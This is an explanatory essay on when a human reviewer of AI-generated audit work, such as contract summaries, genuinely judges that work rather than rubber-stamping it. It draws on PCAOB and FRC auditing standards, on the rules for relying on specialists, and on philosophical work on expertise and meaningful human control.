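# When reviewing AI output counts as exercising judgment rather than rubber-stamping

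## The question, and the audit terms needed to answer it

Human review of AI output means having a person read, check and approve the output before anyone acts on it. A reviewer who would have approved the work even if it had been seriously wrong is rubber-stamping it. In a substantive review, the approval rests on the reviewer's own assessment and so depends on whether the work is right. The two kinds of approval usually look the same in the written record.

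Suppose an auditor is checking a company's sales figures. The figures depend on the terms of 40 large customer contracts, such as when the customer has to pay, what the company must deliver first, and whether the customer can return the goods. An AI tool writes a half-page summary of each contract. The auditor reads the summaries, finds nothing odd, and signs the working paper that records the contracts as reviewed.

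The auditor's signature shows who takes responsibility, and from what date. It is some evidence that the auditor read the summaries, but hardly any evidence about the contracts. Suppose contract 27 lets the customer return everything within a year for a full refund, and the tool left that clause out of its summary. The summary would still read as smoothly as the other 39. An auditor who read only the summaries might catch one that contradicts itself or gives an absurd price, but would see no sign of a missing clause. A colleague who compared a few contracts with their summaries would at least have a chance of finding it, though the signature would not show which check had been done.

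The approval can go wrong even when the tool makes no mistake. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator, gives the example of an auditor using a tool that finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts. The auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts and never looks for the other obligations in them.

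The auditor in these cases is a human in the loop, meaning a person who directs, authorises or reviews an AI system's actions or outputs while it runs. The term describes the auditor's position in the process, so it applies even if they open none of the contracts. An auditor in this position can fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to stop looking for other evidence, because a machine produced it.

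Organisations still rely on the signature. The FRC counts human review as one of four safeguards against bad AI output, alongside the tool's design, the firm's testing and approval of it, and the training and rules for staff. Cohn (2026), in *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight*, reported that PwC, one of the largest audit firms, has been expanding its use of AI while keeping the technology under control. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also restricts certain decisions based solely on automated processing, so whether a person really took part can determine which rules apply.

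An empty review may be worse than no review, because people relax other safeguards when they rely on it. In one of the FRC's worked examples, an imaginary firm uses a tool to summarise the minutes of board meetings. The firm does not demand perfect accuracy from the tool, partly because its auditors must also read the minutes themselves. Without that requirement, it would have tolerated fewer errors. If the auditors skip the minutes, the firm is using a tool it knows to be imperfect, and nobody is checking its summaries.

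The reviewer is also responsible for the result. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the American rules. Its standard on an auditor's general responsibilities, *AS 1000*, requires the partner in charge of an audit to determine that the significant judgments behind the report are appropriate and that sufficient evidence supports them. The standard has no provision for delegating that duty to software.

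### What a financial audit is

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, which show what the company owns and owes and what it earned and spent over the year. Outsiders cannot check these statements themselves, so an independent audit firm examines them and publishes an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. The managers remain responsible for the statements, and the auditor is responsible for the opinion.

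Many people rely on that opinion without ever meeting the auditor. The PCAOB identifies them as existing and potential shareholders, bondholders, lenders and other creditors, and it places the auditor's obligation to protect investors above the auditor's relationship with the company's managers. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) values the US capital market that depends on corporate financial reporting at $73 trillion. The article also reports that people sent the PCAOB dozens of letters naming AI and private equity's growing hold on accounting firms as the two threats it should put first.

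Auditors do not check "the accounts" in one lump. Behind every entry stand claims that the managers make, openly or by implication, and auditors call these claims assertions. In the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, they fall into five categories:

| Assertion | What the managers claim | In the case of the 40 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | The assets and debts exist, and the recorded transactions took place | The 40 sales happened |
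| Completeness | Nothing that belongs in the accounts is missing | There is no 41st contract |
| Valuation or allocation | The amounts are appropriate | The sales figure allows for discounts and likely refunds |
| Rights and obligations | The company holds the rights to its assets, and its recorded debts are its own | The customers owe the money to this company and not to a sister company |
| Presentation and disclosure | The accounts classify, describe and disclose things properly | Unusual terms appear in the notes where the accounting rules require them |

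The AI summaries are useful for only some of these assertions. They may contain a good deal about prices and refund terms, but a reviewer cannot use them to find a contract that the company did not hand over, however carefully they read. A reviewer therefore has to know which assertion the work they are reviewing is supposed to support.

A material misstatement is an error or omission in the accounts that is large or important enough to affect the decisions of the people who use them. It may result from an honest mistake or fraud. For a company with sales of $500 million, a $2,000 slip in one contract would not normally be material, but counting $60 million of sales that customers can still cancel almost certainly would be. Auditors also have to consider misstatements in combination, since several small ones can add up to a material one. An AI tool that makes the same modest mistake in all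 40 summaries could therefore cause a material misstatement even if no single mistake is material.

Audit evidence is all the information, whether it supports or contradicts the managers, that an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the opinion. The PCAOB asks for enough evidence and for evidence of the right quality, meaning relevant to the assertion and reliable. Quantity does not make up for poor quality, so if the auditor has no grounds for trusting the AI tool, 40 of its summaries are not much better than four.

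The PCAOB ranks some kinds of evidence as generally more reliable than others. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. An original document is more reliable than a photocopy or scan, whose reliability depends on the controls over the copying. The board wrote this about copies, but the reasoning seems to apply to language model output too. A summary is further from the contract than a scan is, because somebody or something has chosen what to leave out.

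The auditor aims for reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, which the PCAOB describes as a high level of assurance but not an absolute one. To reach it, the auditor reduces audit risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts, to an appropriately low level. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the audit. Because the rules let the auditor refuse, a clean opinion is supposed to mean that the auditor had grounds to give one.

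Because the standard is reasonable assurance and not certainty, the outcome of a single review is weak evidence of how well the reviewer worked. An auditor can do the job properly, comparing the contracts with the summaries carefully, and still miss an error, or can sign without reading anything when the tool happens to be right.

### Who sets the rules and who inspects the audits

In the United States, the PCAOB does both jobs for audits of public companies. The PCAOB (2026) describes itself as a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee those audits and protect investors. It writes the auditing standards, and its inspectors examine how audit firms have applied them. Every year it publishes inspection reports on the six largest firms, and Cohn (2026) writes in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* that the latest reports indicated better results.

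The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing, which many countries adopt or adapt. It leaves inspecting audits to national regulators. The American and international rules differ, but the people who write them read each other's work. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard setting priorities for the first time* mentions that the PCAOB would consider the IAASB's requirements as it revises its own. The two sets of standards also use different terms. A property valuer or an actuary whose work an auditor uses is a "specialist" in the American standards and an "expert" in the international ones.

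In the United Kingdom, the FRC issues the auditing standards, which build on the international ones, and inspects audits. For its Annual Review of Audit Quality, the FRC (2026) combined inspections of individual audit files with an assessment of each firm's system of quality management, the firm-wide arrangements meant to keep its audits up to standard. Looking at both makes sense for AI because a central team may choose and test a tool that hundreds of audit teams then use.

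Inspectors depend heavily on the audit file, the written record of the work. The PCAOB requires auditors to keep documentation that gives later reviewers the evidence behind the significant conclusions. For the 40 contracts, an inspector would find the summaries, the signature and whatever else the auditor wrote down. If the auditor compared ten contracts with their summaries but didn't note it, the inspector has little evidence of the comparison. An auditor could also write a tidy note without having read the contracts carefully, since the note is easier to produce.

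### Why auditing is a useful model, and where the comparison stops

Long before AI, auditors had the same problem that reviewers of AI output have now. A company's pension debt figure depends on an actuary's calculation, and an oil company's accounts depend on an engineer's estimate of how much oil is in the ground. The auditor is usually neither an actuary nor a petroleum engineer. In the PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025), the board's inspection staff observe that a specialist's work is often not entirely transparent to the auditor, who may lack both full access to it and the specialist's knowledge and skill. They add that such work has become more common as accounting rules call for more estimates.

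The auditor still has to decide whether a company specialist's work is good enough to support an opinion. According to the PCAOB staff, the auditor does not have to redo the work or check that it meets every technical requirement of the specialist's field. But the rules do require the auditor to evaluate it as evidence, which takes much more than filing the report. Someone with 4,000 AI summaries and no time to read 4,000 contracts is in a similar position. That person needs a test of human review that requires more than a signature but less than redoing all the work, and the auditing profession has had to write one.

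The other reason to look at auditing is that outside inspectors later check how auditors did their work and publish what they find. A manager who approves an AI-drafted memo will seldom face this kind of inspection. The published findings document actual cases in which reliance went too far. They cover only the failures that inspectors could see in the files, but most other fields have no comparable record.

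The PCAOB's rules on specialists apply to AI tools only by analogy, because the PCAOB defines a specialist as "a person (or firm)" with special skill or knowledge in a field other than accounting or auditing, and a language model is neither a person nor a firm. The rules on company specialists also exclude people whose special skill is in information technology. Under those rules, the auditor also considers things like professional licences, experience and reputation, which have no obvious counterpart in software that may change with the next update. The analogy may be a very good guide to what a sensible reviewer would do, but an auditor cannot cite it as a rule unless a regulator has addressed AI tools directly.

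Some have begun to. The FRC's guidance of March 2026 covers generative tools, which produce content in response to prompts, and agentic tools, which pursue a goal over several steps with some autonomy. In November the FRC issued narrower guidance on the risk to auditors' independence when they share insights from AI and other technology with the companies they audit (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). In the United States, the American Institute of CPAs, a professional body for accountants, has issued a practice aid with one part on companies' use of AI in their financial reporting and another on auditors' use of it in their own work (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

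The PCAOB has moved more slowly. The closest it has come to a rule on such tools is a set of amendments on technology-assisted analysis of information in electronic form (PCAOB, 2024). In November 2026, its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed five current standard-setting projects, none devoted to AI tools. The board does have a research project on data and technology, and its staff plan guidance on the use of what they call "super intelligence" by companies and auditors. Until that guidance arrives, an American auditor with 40 AI summaries to review can draw on the general rules on evidence and responsibility, the 2024 amendments where they apply, and the analogy with specialists.

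## What separates judging from approving

All of those rules call for an auditor to judge a summary and not merely approve it, but none of them defines the difference exactly. There are at least five plausible criteria. Perhaps a reviewer judges the work if they spend enough time on it, if they sometimes disagree with it, if they redo it, if they understand it, or if they would not have approved it had it been wrong.

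Four imaginary auditors can help test these answers. Each has the same 40 contracts, the same AI tool and the same power to send a summary back.

- Anna reads every contract next to its summary and looks for missing terms. The tool is excellent, all 40 of her summaries are right, and she approves them all.
- Ben rejects about one summary in five at random, because he wants the file to make him look critical.
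- Carla never opens a summary. She has read the firm's test results, which show that the tool very rarely leaves out an important clause, and she approves the whole batch on that basis.
- David approves summaries without looking at the contracts. While searching for a customer's phone number he opens contract 27, happens to see a refund clause that the summary left out, and sends that summary back.

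Most people would probably say that Anna is judging the work and Ben isn't. Carla and David are harder.

### Time spent and disagreement

Organisations are likely to use review time and disagreement as measures of human oversight because they are easy to record. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, proposes review time and the override rate (how often reviewers overrule the output) as indicators of such oversight.

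Review time correctly separates Anna from Carla, but it can mislead in other cases. An auditor could spend an hour improving the grammar of a summary without opening the contract, and a real judgment can be very quick. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, count it as a real decision when someone sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. Most work still requires some minimum time, since nobody can compare a 60-page contract with its summary in four seconds. A very short review is therefore good evidence of rubber-stamping, while a long one is only weak evidence of judgment.

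The override rate is a worse measure of judgment. Ben has the highest rate of the four, and Anna's is zero, the same as Carla's. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding kind of effective oversight as stepping in when the output is wrong and trusting the system when it works well. Ben does neither, and his rejections do some harm because most of the summaries he sends back are fine.

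Chaturvedi and colleagues also suggest asking whether a review "meaningfully alters outputs". Anna altered nothing, so she would fail this test. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why a review that changes nothing can still matter. A supervisor who watches a system closely and never steps in makes no difference to the outputs that go through, but would have prevented a defective one. Their example is a system that doesn't need the supervisor's consent, whereas the 40 summaries need Anna's, but the point seems to apply to her too. Her approval of contract 27 matters because she would have sent the summary back if the refund clause had been missing.

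Since Anna and Carla both agree with the AI every time, an organisation that looks only at disagreements can't tell them apart. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping, which at least covers the relevant cases. A later section covers how to measure the difference.

### Redoing the work and understanding it

An auditor who wrote 40 summaries from scratch and compared them with the tool's would very probably find the missing refund clause, but this would also make the tool pointless. Thorough review uses up the time savings that justified the automation, and Chaturvedi and colleagues list this among the tensions that none of the laws and standards they surveyed resolves.

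People doing serious research rarely repeat each other's work. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, a philosophical essay on relying on experts, observes that scientists don't repeat each other's experiments unless the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy. His main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the groups that analysed it measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not know how the team got a given number in the article.

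Redoing the work can also be worthless. If the auditor runs the same tool on the same contracts again, the new summary of contract 27 may well leave out the same clause.

It seems to matter more whether the second opinion could have differed from the first. In *Experts*, a paper on how novices can judge experts, Goldman (2001) describes two ways a second person's agreement can add something. The second person may reach the conclusion independently, as a second eyewitness does. Or they may listen to the first person's reasons, think of objections the first person never considered, and agree only after answering them. An auditor can do the latter without rewriting any summaries. They can ask what tends to go wrong in a summary of a sales contract, such as a missing refund clause or side agreement, and check the contract for those things.

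A reviewer needs some understanding of the work, because someone who can't follow a contract can't tell a good summary of it from a bad one. But having that understanding doesn't make an approval a judgment, because the reviewer may not use it. Even if David and Ben are both former contracts lawyers, neither drew on what he knew when he approved the summaries. How much understanding a reviewer needs depends on the errors the review has to catch. A later section covers reviewers who lack the skill to do the work themselves.

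### Trusting the tool's record

Hardwig gives Carla a better defence than one might expect. He thinks a person, B, can have good reasons to believe something when only another person, A, has the evidence for it, provided that B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. This holds even if B has not done the inquiry, could not do it, can't assess A's evidence and perhaps can't even understand it. Otherwise, Hardwig argues, we would have to call a very large share of the beliefs in any complex society irrational. He adds that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because a layperson who tries to make up their own mind on a matter for experts will usually end up with a cruder and less reliable belief.

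Hardwig was writing about people, and a tested tool doesn't have reasons the way an expert does. But if good test results can play the same role, Carla's belief that the summary of contract 27 is accurate was reasonable, even if it turns out to be false.

Goldman objects to Hardwig's description of such trust as "blind". A novice may lack the expert's reasons and still have reasons of their own for rating one expert above another. He lists five sources for them:

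- the arguments that the experts give
- the agreement of other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- track records

Interests are often fairly easy to discover. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who found in 1999 that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

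Goldman thinks that track records may be the best of these sources. He argues that novices can check an expert's record even if they can't answer the field's questions themselves, because some questions become easy later. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see the answer. An audit firm can similarly test its tool on old contracts whose terms are no longer in doubt.

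Carla may well be right to trust the tool, but that doesn't make her approval a review of the summaries. As Hardwig points out, B's reasons for trusting A are not evidence for A's claim, and the case for the claim is no stronger once B learns that A has evidence for it. Similarly, the test results plus Carla's signature are no better as evidence about contract 27 than the test results alone.

Carla did judge the tool, since she would have refused to use it if the tests had gone badly. Firms need somebody to make that judgment. Audit firms call it certification, which means testing a tool and approving it for a stated use before audit teams may use it. But Carla had made up her mind before contract 27 arrived, and nothing in the contract or its summary could have changed it. A firm that lists the certification and Carla's signature as two safeguards is counting one safeguard twice. If deferring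 to the tool is the best policy, the firm would do better to say so and drop the signature.

### Whether the approval depends on the work

The remaining criterion asks whether the approval would have changed had the work been wrong. The argument for it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Review exists to stop consequential errors before anyone acts on the work.
2. A review can do this, other than by chance, only if its outcome depends on whether the work is right.
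3. So a review whose outcome does not depend on this does not serve its purpose.

The first premise has good support among people who study oversight. Sterz and colleagues take reducing risk to be the main objective of human oversight, and Gaube and colleagues judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Sterz and colleagues also mention other objectives, including accountability and trust. A company may want a signature only so that somebody is answerable, and Carla's signature can serve that purpose. But that company can't also count her signature as protection against errors, as the FRC does when it lists human review among its safeguards.

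The second premise includes the words "other than by chance" to rule out cases like Ben's. He does stop some errors, but only because every summary, right or wrong, has a one-in-five chance of being sent back. If one summary in 20 was wrong before his review, about one in 20 of those he approves will be wrong too, so anyone who relies on an approved summary is no better off than they would be without his review.

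Goldman gives a mathematical version of this point. He imagines a novice who knows that X believes a hypothesis H, and who wants to know how much it adds that Y believes H as well. Goldman was thinking of human experts, but nothing in his algebra requires X to be a person. Let X be the tool's summary, let H be the claim that the summary is accurate, and let Y be the reviewer's approval. What the approval adds then depends on a single ratio:

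P(Y, given X and H) ÷ P(Y, given X and not-H)

The top half is the probability that the reviewer approves the tool's summary if it is accurate, and the bottom half is the probability that they approve it if it is not. If the two are equal, the ratio is 1 and the approval adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. His extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers who agree with him are no more evidence than the guru alone, and Carla's approval likewise adds no evidence beyond the tool's summary. A reflector doesn't have to agree every time, though. Y could follow X 80% of the time, or 40%, and still add nothing as long as the rate was the same for truths and falsehoods. Ben is this kind of reflector because he approves four summaries in five whatever they contain.

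Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) arrived at a similar test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* by asking when a weapon that selects its own targets is still under human control. They argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough, since that person's whole task might be to push a button when a light goes on. They instead propose a condition called tracking, which requires the system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant human reasons for acting.

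The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. Suppose someone watches Federer serve for the match against Nadal in a Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final between the same two players. Federer goes on to win this year's final. The viewer's belief is true and they had good grounds for it, but they would have believed the same thing if he had lost. An auditor who approves an accurate summary without checking it is in much the same position, because they would have approved an inaccurate one too.

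Right answers can also hide that somebody is checking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An auditor who approves summaries because they are clear and well organised has the same problem. Goldman similarly warns that when experts debate, quick and smooth answers may be a sign of knowledge, but a well-coached witness can give them too.

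David's decision on contract 27 did depend on the work, in a sense, because he would have approved the summary if it had included the refund clause. If the criterion applied to single decisions, he would pass. But Nozick's conditions, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply them, concern what a person would believe when using a particular method. David's method is to sign without looking at the contracts, so he would have missed the omission of almost any other clause. He got contract 27 right by luck, and the rest of his review was rubber-stamping.

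Goldman's remarks on track records suggest how to tell luck from ability. A person can get a yes-or-no question right by guessing, but a doctor who keeps picking the right medicine out of tens of thousands is probably not guessing. If David found missing clauses in ten more contracts, his colleagues should start to suspect he had a method after all.

### Objections

A good judge can still miss an error, so the criterion applies to a way of reviewing rather than to each approval, and a review can meet it to a greater or lesser extent. Suppose a different batch includes a contract with a large discount hidden in an appendix, and Anna overlooks it. On a strict reading of the criterion, she was rubber-stamping, because she approved a summary that was seriously wrong. That reading is too demanding. Goldman's ratio only has to be above 1 for an approval to add some evidence. Santoni de Sio and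 van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how much reliability is enough for a given purpose, and Sterz and colleagues likewise treat effectiveness as a matter of degree.

A reviewer's approval can also be sensitive to some kinds of error but not others. Anna's approval depends on whether the summaries are accurate, but not on whether the company handed over every contract.

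Some decisions have no single right answer. Suppose the tool drafts an estimate of how much money customers will fail to pay, and competent auditors could defend any figure between $4 million and $6 million. Approval can still depend on whether the estimate falls within that range and whether the reasons behind it hold up. A figure of $1 million would be wrong, and so would a figure of $5 million calculated from the wrong list of customers. These checks fit the tracking condition, which covers reasons as well as facts, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant. The criterion still works in such cases, but it is harder to apply because two careful reviewers may reach different conclusions, with no single correct answer to compare them to.

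The third objection is the most serious. A hypothetical fifth auditor, Emil, forwards each summary to his colleague Farah, who compares it with the contract, and he signs whatever she passes. Emil's approval depends on whether the work is right, because Farah's does, but he hasn't judged anything. This objection seems correct, and it means that approval in a substantive review must both depend on whether the work is right and rest on the reviewer's own assessment.

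This extra requirement comes from responsibility, because by signing, Emil tells other people that he made the assessment. It doesn't follow from the purpose of review, since an organisation that only wanted to stop errors could be satisfied with how Emil and Farah work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them to account for its effects. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets both halves of the condition. The same could easily happen if Farah thinks she is only helping Emil, and Emil thinks she has taken care of everything.

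Replacing Farah with a second AI tool would create another problem. Baum and Laux argue that an effective overseer must be able to assess the work at least partly independently of the system under review. Two tools built on the same model might leave out the same clause, and Emil would then approve the same error twice.

A reviewer can have their own reasons without being able to put them into words. The person who hits the stop button by reflex would probably struggle to explain why at the time. An experienced auditor who feels that a summary is off, and opens the contract before she can say why, is still using her own judgment.

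### Ceremonial and substantive review

Chaturvedi and colleagues draw the line slightly differently. They call review "ceremonial" if it is a formal sign-off and "substantive" if it actively questions the evidence, uncertainty and reasoning behind an output. By these definitions, Anna's review is substantive, while Ben's, Carla's and David's are ceremonial. Emil's is also ceremonial because he questions nothing, so his case is easier to classify this way than by the dependence criterion.

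This definition describes what the reviewer does but leaves open whether it affects the outcome. An auditor could question a summary at length and then approve it anyway because the deadline is tomorrow. However, colleagues can see a reviewer asking questions, but they can't observe what would have happened if the work had been wrong. The two definitions therefore work quite well together, with the questioning as visible evidence that the outcome depends on whether the work is right.

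Under both definitions, a compulsory approval does not count as oversight if the reviewer gives it out of habit. Baum and Laux point out that a person who must click "approve" on every decision is a necessary step in the process, but clicking does not make them an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) states that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

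### What the reviewer needs

Chaturvedi and colleagues complain that writers on AI often invoke a human in the loop without specifying what that person reviews, when, with what information and with what authority. Sterz and colleagues, a team from computer science, law, psychology and philosophy, give the most developed account of what a reviewer needs. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

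| Condition | What it requires | An auditor who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world | Rejects a summary, but the team uses it anyway |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation in which they are deciding | Has the summaries but not the contracts |
| Self-control | The person can decide on any course of action open to them and follow it through | Is too exhausted by the 39th summary to pay attention |
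| Fitting intentions | The person's intentions suit the role | Wants to finish early, or, like Ben, wants to look critical |

Sterz and colleagues derive the conditions by asking what someone would need to avert a risk. There must be an action that would avert it, and the person must be able to carry it out. They must also know about the risk and which action would avert it, and they must want to avert it. Anna meets all four conditions. Carla could have opened the contracts but didn't, so she lacked the knowledge that epistemic access requires.

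Causal power rules out what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a process in which nobody takes the reviewer's objections into account. An auditor may read every contract carefully and spot every error, but if the summaries go into the file regardless, the result doesn't depend on the auditor's assessment. There is some evidence that people notice when they lack a real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. These results concern how people felt, not how well they caught errors.

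According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible for reducing the risk and has fitting intentions. This is awkward for organisations that rely on signatures, because an auditor who never had access to the contracts was neither an effective reviewer nor morally responsible for the missing clause, even though the file names them as the approver. Gaube and colleagues describe this as an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility for preventing harm but not the means. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility may work differently.

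Sterz and colleagues derive the four conditions from argument, not experiment. They deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different kinds of control, and they don't say how much effectiveness is enough. Fitting intentions are perhaps the hardest condition for an organisation to secure. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly, but suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

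Sterz and colleagues also discuss 16 factors that can help or hinder a reviewer, from training and domain expertise to exhaustion and time pressure. Accountability can do either. Reviewers who have to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But if they must file a report only when they overrule the tool, they may let a doubtful output stand because they aren't sure they could justify rejecting it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking reviewers to document a reason whether they agree with the tool or overrule it, and to form their own view before they see its recommendation. An auditor can still write an empty reason, but having to explain why the summary of contract 27 is complete at least makes them think about where a refund clause would be.

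## What an auditor must establish before relying on a specialist

Sterz and colleagues argue that a reviewer must know enough about the situation they are deciding in, but don't say how much is enough. Auditing standards have had to be more specific, because auditors rely on specialists all the time. The standards require the auditor to evaluate both the specialist and the particular piece of work. Carla approved 40 summaries because the tool had done well in tests, so she assessed the tool but evaluated none of its summaries. Under these standards, her approval would fall short even if a distinguished lawyer had written the summaries.

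American rules used to require an auditor who used the work of a company's actuary to understand the actuary's methods and assumptions, test the data appropriately, and evaluate whether the findings supported the accounts. But an auditor can understand an assumption without asking whether it is reasonable. The PCAOB's *Amendments to Auditing Standards for Auditor's Use of the Work of Specialists* (2018) replaced the duty to understand the methods and assumptions with a duty to evaluate them. The change took effect for fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2020, according to the PCAOB.

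### Whom the specialist works for

Suppose a manufacturer has promised its workers pensions. An actuary, on the company's staff or from a consulting firm, works out what those promises cost, and the company puts the figure in its accounts. The audit firm may use its own actuary to help check the figure, or it may hire one from outside.

Appendix A of the PCAOB's AS 1105, on audit evidence, covers the company's actuary. Appendix C of AS 1201, on supervising an audit, covers an actuary on the audit firm's staff, and AS 1210 covers an actuary the audit firm hires from outside.

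| Specialist | Role | What the auditor assesses about the specialist | What the auditor does with the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed or hired by the company | Helps to produce the figures | Knowledge, skill and ability; the company's influence over the specialist | Tests the company's data and evaluates the outside data, assumptions and methods |
| Employed by the audit firm | Helps to check the figures | Knowledge, skill and ability; independence from the company | Agrees the division of work, supervises it and reviews the report |
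| Hired by the audit firm from outside | Helps to check the figures | Knowledge, skill and ability; objectivity | Agrees the division of work, reviews the report, and checks further if objectivity is in doubt |

Before the 2018 amendments, auditors had the same duties towards the company's actuary as towards an actuary they had hired themselves. This was odd, since the company's actuary helped produce the number the auditor was supposed to check.

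### Assessing the specialist

A specialist's licence, experience and reputation are useful only if they are relevant to the work the auditor needs done. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620* (2019), the British version of the international standard on experts, gives the example of an actuary who specialises in property and casualty insurance but has limited expertise in pensions.

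The PCAOB tells auditors not to use an outside specialist who lacks sufficient knowledge, skill and ability. It has no such ban for the company's specialist, whom the auditor didn't choose and can't replace. Instead, the less skilled that specialist is, the more persuasive the auditor's evidence must be. The PCAOB staff add that an auditor with doubts might choose not to use the specialist's work, and would then need other evidence for the figure.

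An audit firm may screen specialists centrally, and its auditors can use the results. But according to the PCAOB staff, the partner in charge of an audit is still responsible for deciding whether a particular specialist is suitable for it.

The PCAOB treats a specialist's objectivity as a matter of degree. Suppose the audit firm hires an actuary whose consulting firm also advises the company on executive pay. The auditor can either hire someone else or do additional work on the data, assumptions and methods for which the actuary is responsible. The less objective the actuary, the more additional work the auditor has to do. If objectivity is low, the auditor must evaluate the work as if it came from the company's own specialist.

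The auditor can therefore make up for doubts about a specialist by checking the work more thoroughly. A good specialist's work can need less checking, but even the work of the most eminent and independent actuary needs some.

### Agreeing who does what

Emil signed whatever his colleague Farah had passed, so they might each have thought the other was responsible. The PCAOB's rules on the auditor's own specialists address this risk. Before the work starts, the auditor must agree with the specialist on the specialist's responsibilities and document them. The agreement covers who tests the company's data, who evaluates the assumptions and who evaluates the methods. It also covers whether the specialist will test the company's calculation or develop an independent estimate to compare with it, and what the specialist's report will describe.

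The auditor also has to tell the specialist about anything that could affect the work. An actuary who doesn't know the company plans to close a factory next year may assume the factory's workers will keep earning pension rights for decades.

The auditor reviews the specialist's report to check whether the specialist did the agreed work and whether the conclusions are consistent with the specialist's own results, the other evidence and what the auditor knows about the company. If the actuary's report assumes a stable workforce but the board minutes describe mass redundancies, more work is needed. The PCAOB lets the partner in charge get help with supervision, but the partner remains primarily responsible for the audit.

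### Data, assumptions and methods

The company's specialist needs closer checking. The PCAOB divides this work into evaluating the data, significant assumptions, and methods the specialist used.

The auditor has to test whether data from the company are accurate and complete. For a pension, the main data are the list of members with their ages, salaries and years of service, so the auditor tests whether details such as birth dates are correct and whether every member is included. The auditor usually can't test outside data, such as a published table of death rates, in the same way, but must evaluate whether they are relevant and reliable. A table could be reliable but irrelevant because it covers the wrong country.

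The auditor then evaluates whether the significant assumptions are reasonable. If the actuary developed an assumption, the auditor compares it with other relevant information, such as market data, the company's recent experience, its strategy, and assumptions that are generally accepted in the actuary's field. Assumptions that managers gave to the actuary, such as a forecast of wage growth, fall under the PCAOB's separate rules on accounting estimates, even if they appear in the actuary's report. If an assumption depends on what the company intends to do, the auditor also has to consider whether the company is able to do it.

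Finally, the auditor evaluates whether the specialist's methods are appropriate under the circumstances and the accounting rules. A method that actuaries accept may still be wrong for a particular set of accounts. As part of this evaluation, the auditor checks whether the specialist applied the data and assumptions properly.

The auditor must also read any restrictions, disclaimers and limitations in the specialist's report, because they affect how reliable the work is as evidence. For example, an actuary's report might say that the actuary relied on the company's list of members without checking it. An auditor who had assumed the actuary checked the list would learn that perhaps nobody has. The PCAOB's examples of when additional procedures are ordinarily necessary include such restrictions, disclaimers and limitations, as well as conflicts of interest and findings that contradict other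 evidence.

An auditor who relies on a specialist's model to project each member's pension must find out whether the model was given the right list of members and sensible assumptions, and whether it suits the purpose. The auditor need not rebuild the model or check every technical detail. Inspectors have found audits where the auditors didn't do the required checks, including some where nobody tested the list of employees.

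### How much evidence is enough

Four factors determine how much evidence the auditor needs from evaluating a company specialist's work. The PCAOB staff sort them by what they affect:

- The risk of material misstatement and the significance of the specialist's work to the auditor's conclusion affect how much evidence the auditor needs.
- The specialist's knowledge, skill and ability and the company's power to influence the specialist's judgments affect how reliable the work is as evidence.

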